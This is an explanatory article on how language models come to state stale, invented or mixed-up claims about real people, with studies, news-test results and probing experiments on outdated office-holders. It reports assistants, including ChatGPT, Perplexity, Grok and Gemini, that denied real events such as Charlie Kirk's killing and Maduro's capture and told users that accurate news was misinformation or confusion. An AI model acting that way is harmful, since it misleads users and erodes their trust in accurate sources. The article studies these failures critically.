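# How language models should handle claims about real and living people

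## How a model comes to make a claim about a person

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models, and users routinely ask them questions about other people, such as whether an actor is still alive, who runs a city, or why a businessman ended up in court. The person being asked about usually isn't part of the conversation and may never see the answer. Some answers are wrong, and a wrong answer can damage someone's reputation or lead to them losing a job. The practical question is what a model should store, check, date, source or leave out when it writes about a real person.

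In an invented example, Owen Tarrick became mayor of the town of Dunmere in 2019 and resigned in March 2026 to care for a sick parent. He never faced criminal charges. Another Owen Tarrick, an accountant at the far end of the country, went to prison for fraud in 2021. In December 2026, someone asks an assistant who Owen Tarrick is. The underlying model's training data ends in January 2026.

### Weights, cutoffs and searches

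A language model is trained to guess the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guess is close to random. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, so that a fitting word becomes more likely next time. It repeats this over millions of sentences. The finished model answers questions in the same way. It computes which words could plausibly come next, picks one partly by chance, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can get different answers.

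According to OpenAI, the model keeps no copies of its training text, though models can reproduce some passages that recur often in it. The model's associations with Owen Tarrick are spread across its weights, which make words like "mayor" and "Dunmere" more likely when his name appears, so there is no single record of him to correct. OpenAI filters out sites that collect personal information, but ordinary web pages also contain a lot of information about people, and the company expects personal details to surface for those whose information "appears multiple times on the public internet".

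A model's training cutoff is the latest date its training text covers, and the model answers questions long after that date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a reference page for developers, gives June 2026 as that model's cutoff. The company released the model on 1 September 2026 and will not retire it before September 2027, when its newest training text will be well over a year old.

A model's training cutoff can overstate how current its knowledge is. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data. The developer page lists February 2025 as the same model's "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is fullest. Training data about the last few months is probably thin because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. If Tarrick had resigned in December 2025, just inside the cutoff,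 the training text might have held one short news item about it, compared with six years of articles that call him mayor.

Asking a model for its training cutoff does not reliably show how current its knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes models that state too early a date while making up events from long after their training text ends. It also finds several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly left by separate stages of training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses 18 questions whose answers change on a schedule, such as who is the most recently inaugurated US president, so each answer implies a year. No model's answers all implied the same year. A model's information about office-holders seems to be current for some offices and years out of date for others.

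The usual fix is retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents and the model answers from both the documents and the question. Retrieval is a separate step that may not happen. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, gives the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026 and separately lists web search as a supported tool.

A search can also bring back old pages. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had reversed, in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They used only questions that a model answered correctly unaided, then gave it one outdated document. In medicine, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers. Adding dates helped only a little. An explicit statement of when the old guidance had stopped applying did help. With that statement, Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, switched to the right answer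 in all 50 test cases. None of these cases concerned people, but a council web page from 2024 with Tarrick's photograph is a similar kind of document. It was accurate when it was written, and nothing on it shows when it stopped being accurate.

### Claims that expire

"Owen Tarrick is the mayor of Dunmere" is a status claim, a statement about a person that is true only for a period. Being alive, being married, holding an office and being in prison are all statuses. A birthplace is a lasting fact, one that stays true. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) calls the two kinds mutable and immutable facts. Across six language models, it reports consistent differences between them in the models' confidence and in how the facts responded to updating.

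*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea precisely. The history of a post, such as mayor of Dunmere, is a list of holders h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, each with a start date and an end date. The right answer at time t is the holder hᵢ for whom startᵢ ≤ t < endᵢ. A fact has "drifted" for a model when the right answer at its training cutoff differs from the right answer now. The mayoralty of Dunmere drifted in March for a model with a January 2026 cutoff, but not for one with a June cutoff.

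The question "who is the mayor?" therefore has no right answer until someone fixes a date, and everyday speech leaves the date out. Putting it back changes the claim. "Tarrick was mayor from 2019 to March 2026" is a lasting fact, and so is "as of January 2026, Tarrick was mayor", which remains true however late anyone reads it. An as-of date of this kind costs a few words. (Databases such as Wikidata go further and can separate valid time, when a fact holds in the world, from record time, when the database holds it as true.)

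Questions whose answers change over time are common enough to affect the tests that developers use to grade models. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) examined six standard question sets and found that on average 10% of the questions were of this kind, with 18% in the worst set. An up-to-date model can lose marks for a correct answer because the answer key is old.

### Three ways to get a mayor wrong

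Suppose the assistant replies that Owen Tarrick is the mayor of Dunmere. This is a stale answer, meaning one that was once true but no longer is. Elbadry and colleagues recorded many of these, including one from a 2023 model that named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. Most stale answers are only a nuisance, but some do damage because people draw conclusions from them. *Un errore dell'AI attribuisce una campagna alla persona sbagliata*, published by the Italian trade outlet Spot and Web in September 2026, reported that AI systems had named Rodney Rambo, a former marketing chief of the shoe company Converse, as the person responsible for a campaign that came out after Rambo had left. The article links the error to the spread of Rambo's personal data and to threats. Rambo had once held the job but was never responsible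 for the campaign.

Now suppose the assistant replies that Tarrick resigned after police charged him with taking bribes from a developer. This is an invented claim, a statement that was never true of anyone in the role or event described. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why such claims are to be expected. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can't predict a birthday from a person's name, so it can only learn the date from text, and one mention is often too few. The paper shows mathematically that after the first stage of training, the error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Adam Kalai, the lead author, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday three times,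 telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, since they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

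Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, comes to guess about a person. The model declines to answer by default, because a circuit that leads to a refusal is active unless something suppresses it. A familiar name suppresses it, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown person. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for a known answer, the model asserted that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention when a name is familiar but the model has learned nothing else about the person.

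A small-town mayor's name appears in local news often enough for a model to find it familiar, but details about the mayor rarely appear. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites a well-established finding that models tend to invent facts about subjects that are rare in their training text. News about mayors who resign often involves a scandal, so a bribery charge is a plausible way to continue a sentence about one. Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. It gave more right answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones.

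A third possible reply is that Tarrick went to prison for fraud in 2021, which is true of the accountant. This is an identity mix-up, in which a fact about one person is attached to another. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) points out that "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, and that the same person or team can go by several names, so a model has to rely on context. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average, and showed that models write biographies in which the individual statements are true but the whole describes no real person.

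Searching can make a mix-up more likely, because a search for a name returns pages about everyone with that name. *Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) introduced 5,000 questions about people and things that share a name. Models did significantly worse on these otherwise simple questions when given retrieved pages that conflicted because of the shared name.

A model may confuse people who appear in the same story, as it can confuse people who share a name. James Keene's account of working for the FBI became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges in a lawsuit that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him in June 2026 as serving a life sentence, as Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports. The allegations are unproven. If the answer did appear, one possible explanation is that the system attributed to Keene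 a sentence that belongs to someone else in the story.

| | Stale answer | Invented claim | Identity mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply about Tarrick | He is the mayor | He faced bribery charges | He went to prison for fraud |
| Was it ever true? | Yes, until March 2026 | No | Yes, of the accountant |
| Usual cause | The world changed after the text did | Too little text, and a guess | One name, two people |
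| What helps | A fresh search and an as-of date | A source for the claim, or silence | Checking age, job and place before joining facts |
| Typical harm | Confusion, misplaced blame | A false accusation | Another person's record |

All of these replies are confident, grammatical sentences, and measuring the model's uncertainty does not reliably separate them either. Elbadry and colleagues measured how widely a model spreads probability over possible next words. Stale answers showed somewhat more spread than correct ones, and invented answers showed more still, but the ranges overlapped heavily. A filter set at the 80th percentile of uncertainty let through 55% of the stale answers. Their scheme has no separate category for mix-ups, so an answer that named a namesake who never held the post would count as invented.

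In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, objected that ChatGPT described him as convicted and jailed over a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, recounts the case. The model may have attributed someone else's conviction to Hood, or it may have made the conviction up, and a reader could not tell which from the sentence alone.

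The cause of an error matters because a remedy for one error can be useless or worse for another. Adding an as-of date corrects "Tarrick is the mayor", but it only makes an invented bribery charge look precise. A fresh search finds the new mayor and may also find the accountant's trial. The kind of error also doesn't determine how much harm it does. If an appeal court cleared the accountant in the autumn of 2026, an answer that still called him a convicted fraudster would only be out of date, but it could harm him more than most invented claims.

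### The living and the dead

All this matters more when the person is alive. Living people can lose their jobs, and strangers can find them at home. Much of the law also distinguishes the living from the dead. The European Union's data protection regulation covers living people, though member states may add rules for the dead, and American defamation law generally doesn't allow claims over statements about someone who has died. OpenAI lets people in certain jurisdictions object to its models' processing of their personal data.

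Whether someone is alive is a status claim, but an unusual one because the status changes only once. Outdated information can lead a model to describe a dead person as living, but it can't explain why a model would declare a living person dead, since that was never true. In that case, the model has repeated a false report, invented the death, or confused the person with someone who died. When it is unclear whether someone has died, Wikipedia's editors presume the person is living until a reliable source confirms the death.

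## Assistants that named a dead pope and denied a president's capture

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him the following month. At the end of May, journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle and the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked AI assistants who the pope was. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all named Francis.

### The broadcasters' test

The journalists were taking part in a study led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, broadcasters from 22 organizations in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 questions to those three assistants and to Perplexity, an AI search engine. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) explains that the questions came from real audiences, the broadcasters used the free versions of the assistants, and each question began with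 a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and similar criteria. They did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), an article by a German broadcaster that took part.

The broadcasters collected over 3,000 responses, and the main figures are based on the 2,709 that answered the shared questions. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and Gemini did far worse on sourcing than the other assistants. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%. Because the 45% figure includes sourcing problems, it is a poor guide to how often an assistant gets a person's status wrong. The 20% figure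 is closer, but it also covers altered quotations and wrong numbers. The EBU lists outdated information among the most common problems but doesn't give a separate rate for it.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all wrongly named Francis as the current pope. ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, which is irrelevant, perhaps because the journalists had asked for Yle's sources. Gemini cited nothing. Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and said he was the current pope, then immediately gave the correct date of his death. Missing information can't explain Copilot's mistake, since the date was in its answer. An answer that gives the date a status ended shouldn't also state that status in the present tense, and a simple check for this would have caught the mistake.

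ChatGPT also told DW that Olaf Scholz was chancellor of Germany, a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over, and that Jens Stoltenberg was secretary general of NATO, a post Mark Rutte held by then. Gemini gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT the name of a former justice minister. Gemini and ChatGPT each described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a future possibility, and Gemini cited a White House page that had the correct information. The assistants rarely abstained (declined to state a claim because the support for it was too weak), refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions.

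These results are now a year and a half old. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since replaced both. The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. As a rough comparison over time, the share of assistant responses with a significant issue in the BBC's own data fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

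Chatbots scored much better in a February 2026 test described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Researchers gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from the same day's BBC News reports, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, which is how people normally use them. In over 70% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot had either found no relevant page or answered from a page about something slightly different. When it found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer.

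### A killing and a capture

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The next day, Perplexity's account on the social network X replied that a post about the killing seemed to contain misinformation because "Charlie Kirk is still alive", as NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) documents. The account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, described a video of the shooting as satire and wrote that Kirk was "fine and active as ever". CBS News found a dozen Grok posts from the day after the killing that described Kirk as alive, and a Perplexity post that called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on his death was fake. A Perplexity spokesperson told CBS News that the account lacked improvements the company had made to its technology. The company then removed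 the account from X.

"Kirk is alive" was out of date, since it had been true until the day before. The claim that the video was satire was invented, and it dismissed evidence that Kirk had died. The presumption of life that Wikipedia's editors follow doesn't excuse either claim, because reliable sources had already confirmed the death. Even before that, the rule would have supported saying that there was no confirmed report of a death yet, but not that the footage was staged.

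Within a few days, Grok denied a well-documented death and also repeated a rumour that named the wrong man as the suspect in the shooting. It attributed the identification to CNN, The New York Times and Fox News, but NewsGuard found that none of them had reported it. The man was a 77-year-old retired banker who was in Toronto at the time.

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, an editor at the magazine Wired asked four assistants about it. The editor also consulted Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, who reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant handled the question but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation might have caused the confusion. Perplexity rejected the premise of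 the question, stated that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", and attributed contrary reports to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

### Deciding when to search

Wired attributed such answers to the training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school, tested that explanation by asking ChatGPT the same question on 5 January. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model between 3 and 5 January, so the Tow Center concluded that the failure came from how ChatGPT decides when to search.

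A rival explanation comes from Marcus, who tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after the Wired editor's failed queries and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem". But a reporter's test in Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (5 January 2026) suggests that any patch was narrow. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture, while ChatGPT drew on news articles but treated them as speculative. Asked later whether the capture was legal, ChatGPT called the event fictitious and said that Trump was not the sitting president. One session is weak evidence, but it is consistent with ChatGPT searching for some questions and not others, even within a single conversation.

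Assistants don't search every time because searching costs money and slows the answer. An automated routing system decides from the question and its context whether a search is worthwhile. Companies don't disclose how their routing works, and it can fail. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud". As a result, it spent less computing power on the question and may have answered from old data.

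*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives a glimpse of the instructions involved. Its researchers extracted a prompt from one of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models that lists when to use the web. One trigger is information that changes often, with news, weather, prices and sports among the examples. Another tells the model to search "any time you would otherwise refuse to answer" because its knowledge might be out of date. That second instruction has a gap. A model whose training text consistently calls Maduro president has no reason to refuse, so the trigger doesn't fire in the cases where a confident answer is wrong. (Training text also tends to favour former office-holders, simply because more of it describes them.)

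The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) examined questions that models could not answer from stored knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98% to 99% of the time when the question contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", and 77% to 82% of the time when it did not. Mistral Small, which rarely searched, did so for 34% of questions with a cue and 2% of those without. The researchers defined the cues roughly and after the fact, so the exact gap is uncertain. Questions such as "Who is the pope?" and "Who is the mayor of Dunmere?" contain no time cue.

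A better rule would trigger a search whenever the answer contains a status claim, regardless of how the user phrased the question or how sure the model is. Developers could test for this directly, but when *Look It Up* appeared in November 2025, no standard test measured how accurately or selectively the leading commercial models used web search.

Wired described the wrong answers about Maduro as "expected behavior". The Tow Center calls them a product defect, because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search based on what the user asks, and Perplexity promises real-time sources from the web. Wired's description is fair for a language model on its own, which has no information from after its training cutoff. It is less convincing for a product that includes search, especially since two competitors handled the question on the same day. Wired's advice to remember that these systems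 may be out of date is still useful, but Columbia Journalism Review points out that it makes users responsible for predicting whether the product will search, a decision they can neither see nor control.

### Telling users that they are confused

Both assistants could have given an honest answer about Maduro without searching. "As of September 2024, Maduro was president of Venezuela; this answer does not cover later events" is true and shows the reader what to check. Perplexity's answer included an as-of date, but this helped little because the rest of the answer denied the capture and told the user where the supposedly false story had probably come from.

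The training text doesn't support such a denial. A text collection that ends in September 2024 contains no report of an event in January 2026 whether or not the event took place, so the absence of reports isn't evidence either way. The model can fairly treat the capture of a president as unlikely in advance, but that is a reason to look it up. The user's question is also some evidence of a capture, since people rarely ask about one that nobody has reported.

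A denial also does harm that an outdated answer doesn't. Someone who reads that Maduro is president will realise that the assistant is out of date when they see the news. But if they have already seen accurate news and the assistant calls it misinformation, they have a reason to distrust the accurate source and stop checking. The broadcasters had met this problem in 2025, when they asked why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. The astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of a planned eight days. Gemini told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that this was a misconception and listed "Possible Reasons for Your Confusion", including science fiction films. Similarly, if a resident of Dunmere asks why Owen Tarrick resigned, an assistant that blames online rumours makes his resignation, a true and harmless fact, seem like an attempt to discredit him.

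Making models more willing to accept what users say would also make them more likely to accept false claims. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the Stanford researchers also added one false detail to each of a set of news questions. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A model can't determine from its weights whether a surprising premise is a false accusation or this morning's news, but searching helps in both cases. Grok 4 flagged only 59% of the false details, compared with 80% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave more correct final answers because its searches often found the real facts anyway.

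### How fast a status expires

The case for searching depends partly on how likely a stored fact is to be out of date. A rough estimate assumes that an office changes hands at a constant rate and that its holders stay for T months on average. The chance that the same person still holds the office after t months is then exp(−t/T), so the chance of a new holder is 1 − exp(−t/T).

If an office's holders serve four years on average, T is 48 months, and the chance that the office has a new holder 14 months after the training cutoff is 1 − exp(−14/48), or about 25%. A 14-month gap is realistic because Claude Fable 5.1 will still be in service that long after its cutoff. If asked about 100 such offices at that point, a model without search would give around 25 outdated answers, even if it had learned every holder correctly.

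Deaths need a different calculation, because the risk rises with age. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, gives an 85-year-old man a 9.3% chance of dying within a year and an 86-year-old man a 10.3% chance. An 85-year-old man therefore has a 10.9% chance of dying within 14 months, based on a year at the first rate and two months at the second. For an 85-year-old woman, the 14-month chance is 8.5%.

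| Status at the cutoff | Changed after 6 months | After 14 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds an office with a mean tenure of four years | 11.8% | 25.3% | 39.3% |
| Man aged 85, alive | 4.7% | 10.9% | 18.7% |
| Woman aged 85, alive | 3.7% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Man aged 45, alive | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The constant-rate formula would have overstated the 85-year-old man's risk of dying. His average remaining life is 6.04 years, so the formula gives about 18% over 14 months instead of 10.9%, because it spreads the high risks of his nineties evenly over all his remaining years. Holding his current risk constant causes the opposite error over longer periods. It predicts that 38.5% of 85-year-old men will die within five years, whereas the table shows 46%. The table also describes an average American, and a particular person may be much healthier or already seriously ill.

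Fixed terms break the assumption in another way. If an office's holder always leaves after exactly four years and the cutoff falls at a random point in the term, the chance of a change within 14 months is 14/48, or 29%, close to the formula's 25%. For any particular holder, though, the chance is either zero or 100%, depending on whether the term ends within those months. If a model has the end date of a term, it should use that date instead of an average. Changes also come in groups. When a government falls, status claims about its whole cabinet can go out of date within a week, so an assistant that is wrong about one minister is probably wrong about several.

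None of these figures account for someone asking the question, either. People are more likely to ask whether an actor is alive when they have just seen a report of his death. Suppose a 45-year-old actor has a 0.5% chance of having died since the cutoff, and people are 50 times as likely to ask about him if he has died. Once someone asks, the chance that he is dead rises to about 20%. The factor of 50 is invented, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt, and a system that used only the life table to decide whether to search would miss it.

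## Experiments on why models name former office-holders

The estimate of how fast offices change hands assumed that a model names whoever held each office at its training cutoff. In practice, models often name someone who had left before then, even when the training text covered the successor. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the model in such cases lacks the successor's name or has it but gives the older name. The distinction matters because retrieval and further training supply missing information, whereas a model that already has the name may only need a better question.

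### When the older name wins

The researchers collected 8,746 handovers from Wikidata, a public database that records who held which post and when. The handovers took place between 2010 and 2024 and involve heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each former holder had served at least 180 days, long enough for some text to mention them, and the successor's term began within 60 days of the end of theirs. The dataset includes the 2012 change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as president of France, but not Stephen Harper's successive terms as prime minister of Canada, because nobody else held the post between them. The researchers applied these rules with software and had not finished checking a sample by hand when the paper appeared.

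The four models are Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen-2.5. Their weights are open, so anyone can download them. All are base models, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants.

Each model received a plain question, such as "Who is the president of France?", and a dated one, such as "As of 2014, who was the president of France?" Left to write freely, the models often produced something other than a name. Hossain and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two names. If q is the plain question and d is the date, the model has a "parametric temporal conflict" when both of these conditions hold:

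P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, d) ≫ P(old | q, d)

Here P(old | q) is the probability of the older name given the plain question. In words, the model favours the former holder when the question has no date and clearly favours the successor when it has a date from the successor's term, though in the actual counts any lead was enough. The conflict is "parametric" because both names are in the model's parameters, or weights.

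A model that has learned neither name will still score one of them higher, so the researchers added a filter. It keeps a handover only if, given the dated question, the newer name has an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a word or piece of a word). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be at least about 5%. For example, a three-token name with probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50% passes because their geometric mean is about 8%. The test is lenient, since the probability of that whole name is only 0.05%. The researchers counted handovers that failed the test as missing knowledge. The filter kept 28% of the handovers for the smallest model and 66% for Llama.

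Among the remaining handovers, conflicts made up 4.1% for the smaller Qwen model, 7.1% for the larger one, 8.5% for Mistral and 10.3% for Llama. They were most common for heads of state, at 6.6% to 23.5% of those handovers, depending on the model. One possible reason is that years of news about a president make the older name much more common in the training text, but Hossain and colleagues did not test this directly. In the three larger models, the rate peaked for handovers in 2020 and 2021. Those were probably early enough for the training text to include the successor, but late enough that it still mostly named the predecessor.

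Conflicts explain only a small part of the errors, though. In every model, the older name scored higher in 53% to 54% of the 8,746 handovers. That is close to chance, which suggests that the models had barely learned either name for many of the posts. For Llama, 7.3% of all handovers met the two conditions before filtering, or about one in seven of those where the older name scored higher. In the rest, adding a date did not put the successor ahead.

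### What a date in the question does

Starting the question with a short date, as in "In 2014:", restored the newer holder in 61% to 81% of conflicts. This figure is inflated because the researchers had selected conflicts that a differently worded date could fix, so it is more informative to compare prompts on the same cases. The instruction to "answer with the current, most up-to-date fact" restored the newer holder in only 15% to 42% of them, making it a much weaker cue than a date.

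Adding a date to the question also turned some right answers wrong. The share of handovers on which Llama favoured the newer name rose from 46.0% to 50.5%. Llama switched to the newer name on 7.3% of handovers, so it must have switched away from it on about 2.8%.

A more practical limit is that every date in these tests fell within the successor's term. Someone who doesn't know about a handover can't choose a date that way and would naturally use today's, which may be a year or more after the model's cutoff.

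The researchers also looked at where in the model the older name gets ahead of the newer one. A model computes its output in successive stages called layers. While a model processed the plain question, the researchers replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the dated question. At the layer where this swap had the most effect, it put the newer name ahead in 72% to 85% of conflicts. The layers with the most effect were all in the later part of the model.

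### Changes after the cutoff

Elbadry and colleagues studied drift, in which the right answer has changed since the training cutoff. They wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairpersons and company owners, each with a full dated list of holders, so they could classify almost any name a model gave. They tested six small chat models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The examples below come from the oldest, Llama-2.

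| Answer | Changed since the cutoff? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The right holder | No | Chair of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| An earlier holder | No | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Someone who left before the cutoff | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
| The holder at the cutoff | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
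| Someone who never held the post | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

Thomas Tuchel had left Paris Saint-Germain before Llama-2's cutoff, so that answer was out of date even relative to the model's training data. When a post had a new holder since the cutoff, Llama-2 named a former holder 355 times and an invented one 864 times. These small models, asked about often obscure posts, made up holders more often than they named former ones.

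The researchers then tested whether a model's internal state shows that a fact has changed. As a model writes an answer, each layer produces a list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. This gives a score, w·h + b, where w is the list of weights. The researchers chose the weights using facts labelled as changed or unchanged, then tested the probe on other facts.

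They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Even with an AUROC of 0.9, most of the probe's warnings can be false alarms if very few facts have changed.

The drift probe's AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 across models. Methods based on the model's confidence or uncertainty, or on probes trained to recognise true statements, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

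### Why confidence doesn't reveal a stale answer

Semantic entropy, one of the weak methods, involves asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree in meaning. This can expose guesses, because they vary, but a stale answer usually stays the same because the model recalls the same former holder each time. When confidence was measured by the spread of probability over possible next words, 31% of stale answers were more confident than the median correct answer.

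Elbadry and colleagues also tracked how much each layer added to the score of the model's chosen name. The pattern was similar for stale and invented answers in every model, with correlations between 0.82 and nearly 1. The final confidence therefore seems to depend on how strongly the model favors a name, whether or not the name is still right.

The internal states contain information that the confidence figures don't capture. A separate probe distinguished stale answers from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. The lowest score, for Qwen-2.5, is uncertain because that model had produced only 18 stale answers of the relevant kind.

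It is odd that a model's internal state could reflect a handover that happened after its training text ended. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the probe detects what the model has learned. Their main evidence comes from asking two models with different cutoffs the same questions about posts that changed hands between the cutoffs. The probe for the older model gave the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons.

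This evidence isn't conclusive, because each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels. A probe could work partly from the year in the question and the kind of post, much as the tenure formula does. For example, a football team has probably changed coaches within three years of the cutoff, whoever the coach was. The researchers reduced this problem by using only questions about years after the cutoff, which lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. But even among those years, a change is more likely to have happened by a later one. If the probe mainly estimates how likely an answer is to go out of date, it could still be useful, but a list of typical terms of office and today's date might do the same job more simply.

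The models seem to make little use of this signal. When the researchers removed the corresponding direction from Llama-2's internal state, none of 300 answers changed. A developer would have to extract the signal and use it to start a search.

### Why one probe worked and another failed

Hossain and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recognise conflicts. Its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, and at their main threshold it caught between 3% and 23% of conflicts. This probe and the more successful drift probe had different targets, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

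Drift depends on whether a post changed hands after the cutoff, and the kind of post and the date in question give some indication of that. A conflict depends on which of two learned names a particular model gives, and the question gives little indication of that. The four models flagged 1,287 handovers between them, but only six appeared on all four lists, so a developer could not use one list of risky offices for every model. The measurements also differed, as Elbadry and colleagues recorded the model's state as it began its answer to a dated question, while Hossain and colleagues used its state after an undated question, before any answer.

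Owen Tarrick's resignation in March 2026 could cause either drift or a conflict. A model with a January cutoff has drift, because its weights contain nothing about a successor and no wording of the question can bring out the right name. A model with a June cutoff may have learned the successor's name and still answer "Tarrick". This is a conflict, and a question that specifies the date might resolve it. The user sees the same wrong name in both cases. A search can fix both problems unless it returns an outdated page, which Ahmed and colleagues found can overturn a right answer.

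### No single current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* suggests that models have no single internal calendar to reset, so giving them today's date may not be a simple remedy. The researchers asked two sizes of the open model OLMo 2, whose training text ends around 2023, about 18 recurring facts, including the latest Olympic host cities, Nobel laureates and heads of government. The answers implied no consistent year. The base versions gave the current answer 4% of the time, a real but older one 81% of the time and an invented one 15% of the time. Versions trained further as assistants declined to answer 54% of the time and rarely invented anything.

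Verb tense gave a much better estimate of the date. The researchers had models continue phrases such as "In 2015 there" and noted the year at which the most likely next word changed from "was" or "were" to "is", "are" or "will". Across 13 base models, that year was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff. A model can therefore use the right tense for 2023 and still name a prize winner from several years earlier. Older text about a post remains after its holder changes, and *LLMLagBench* cites earlier work that found outdated and duplicated pages in newer collections of web text.

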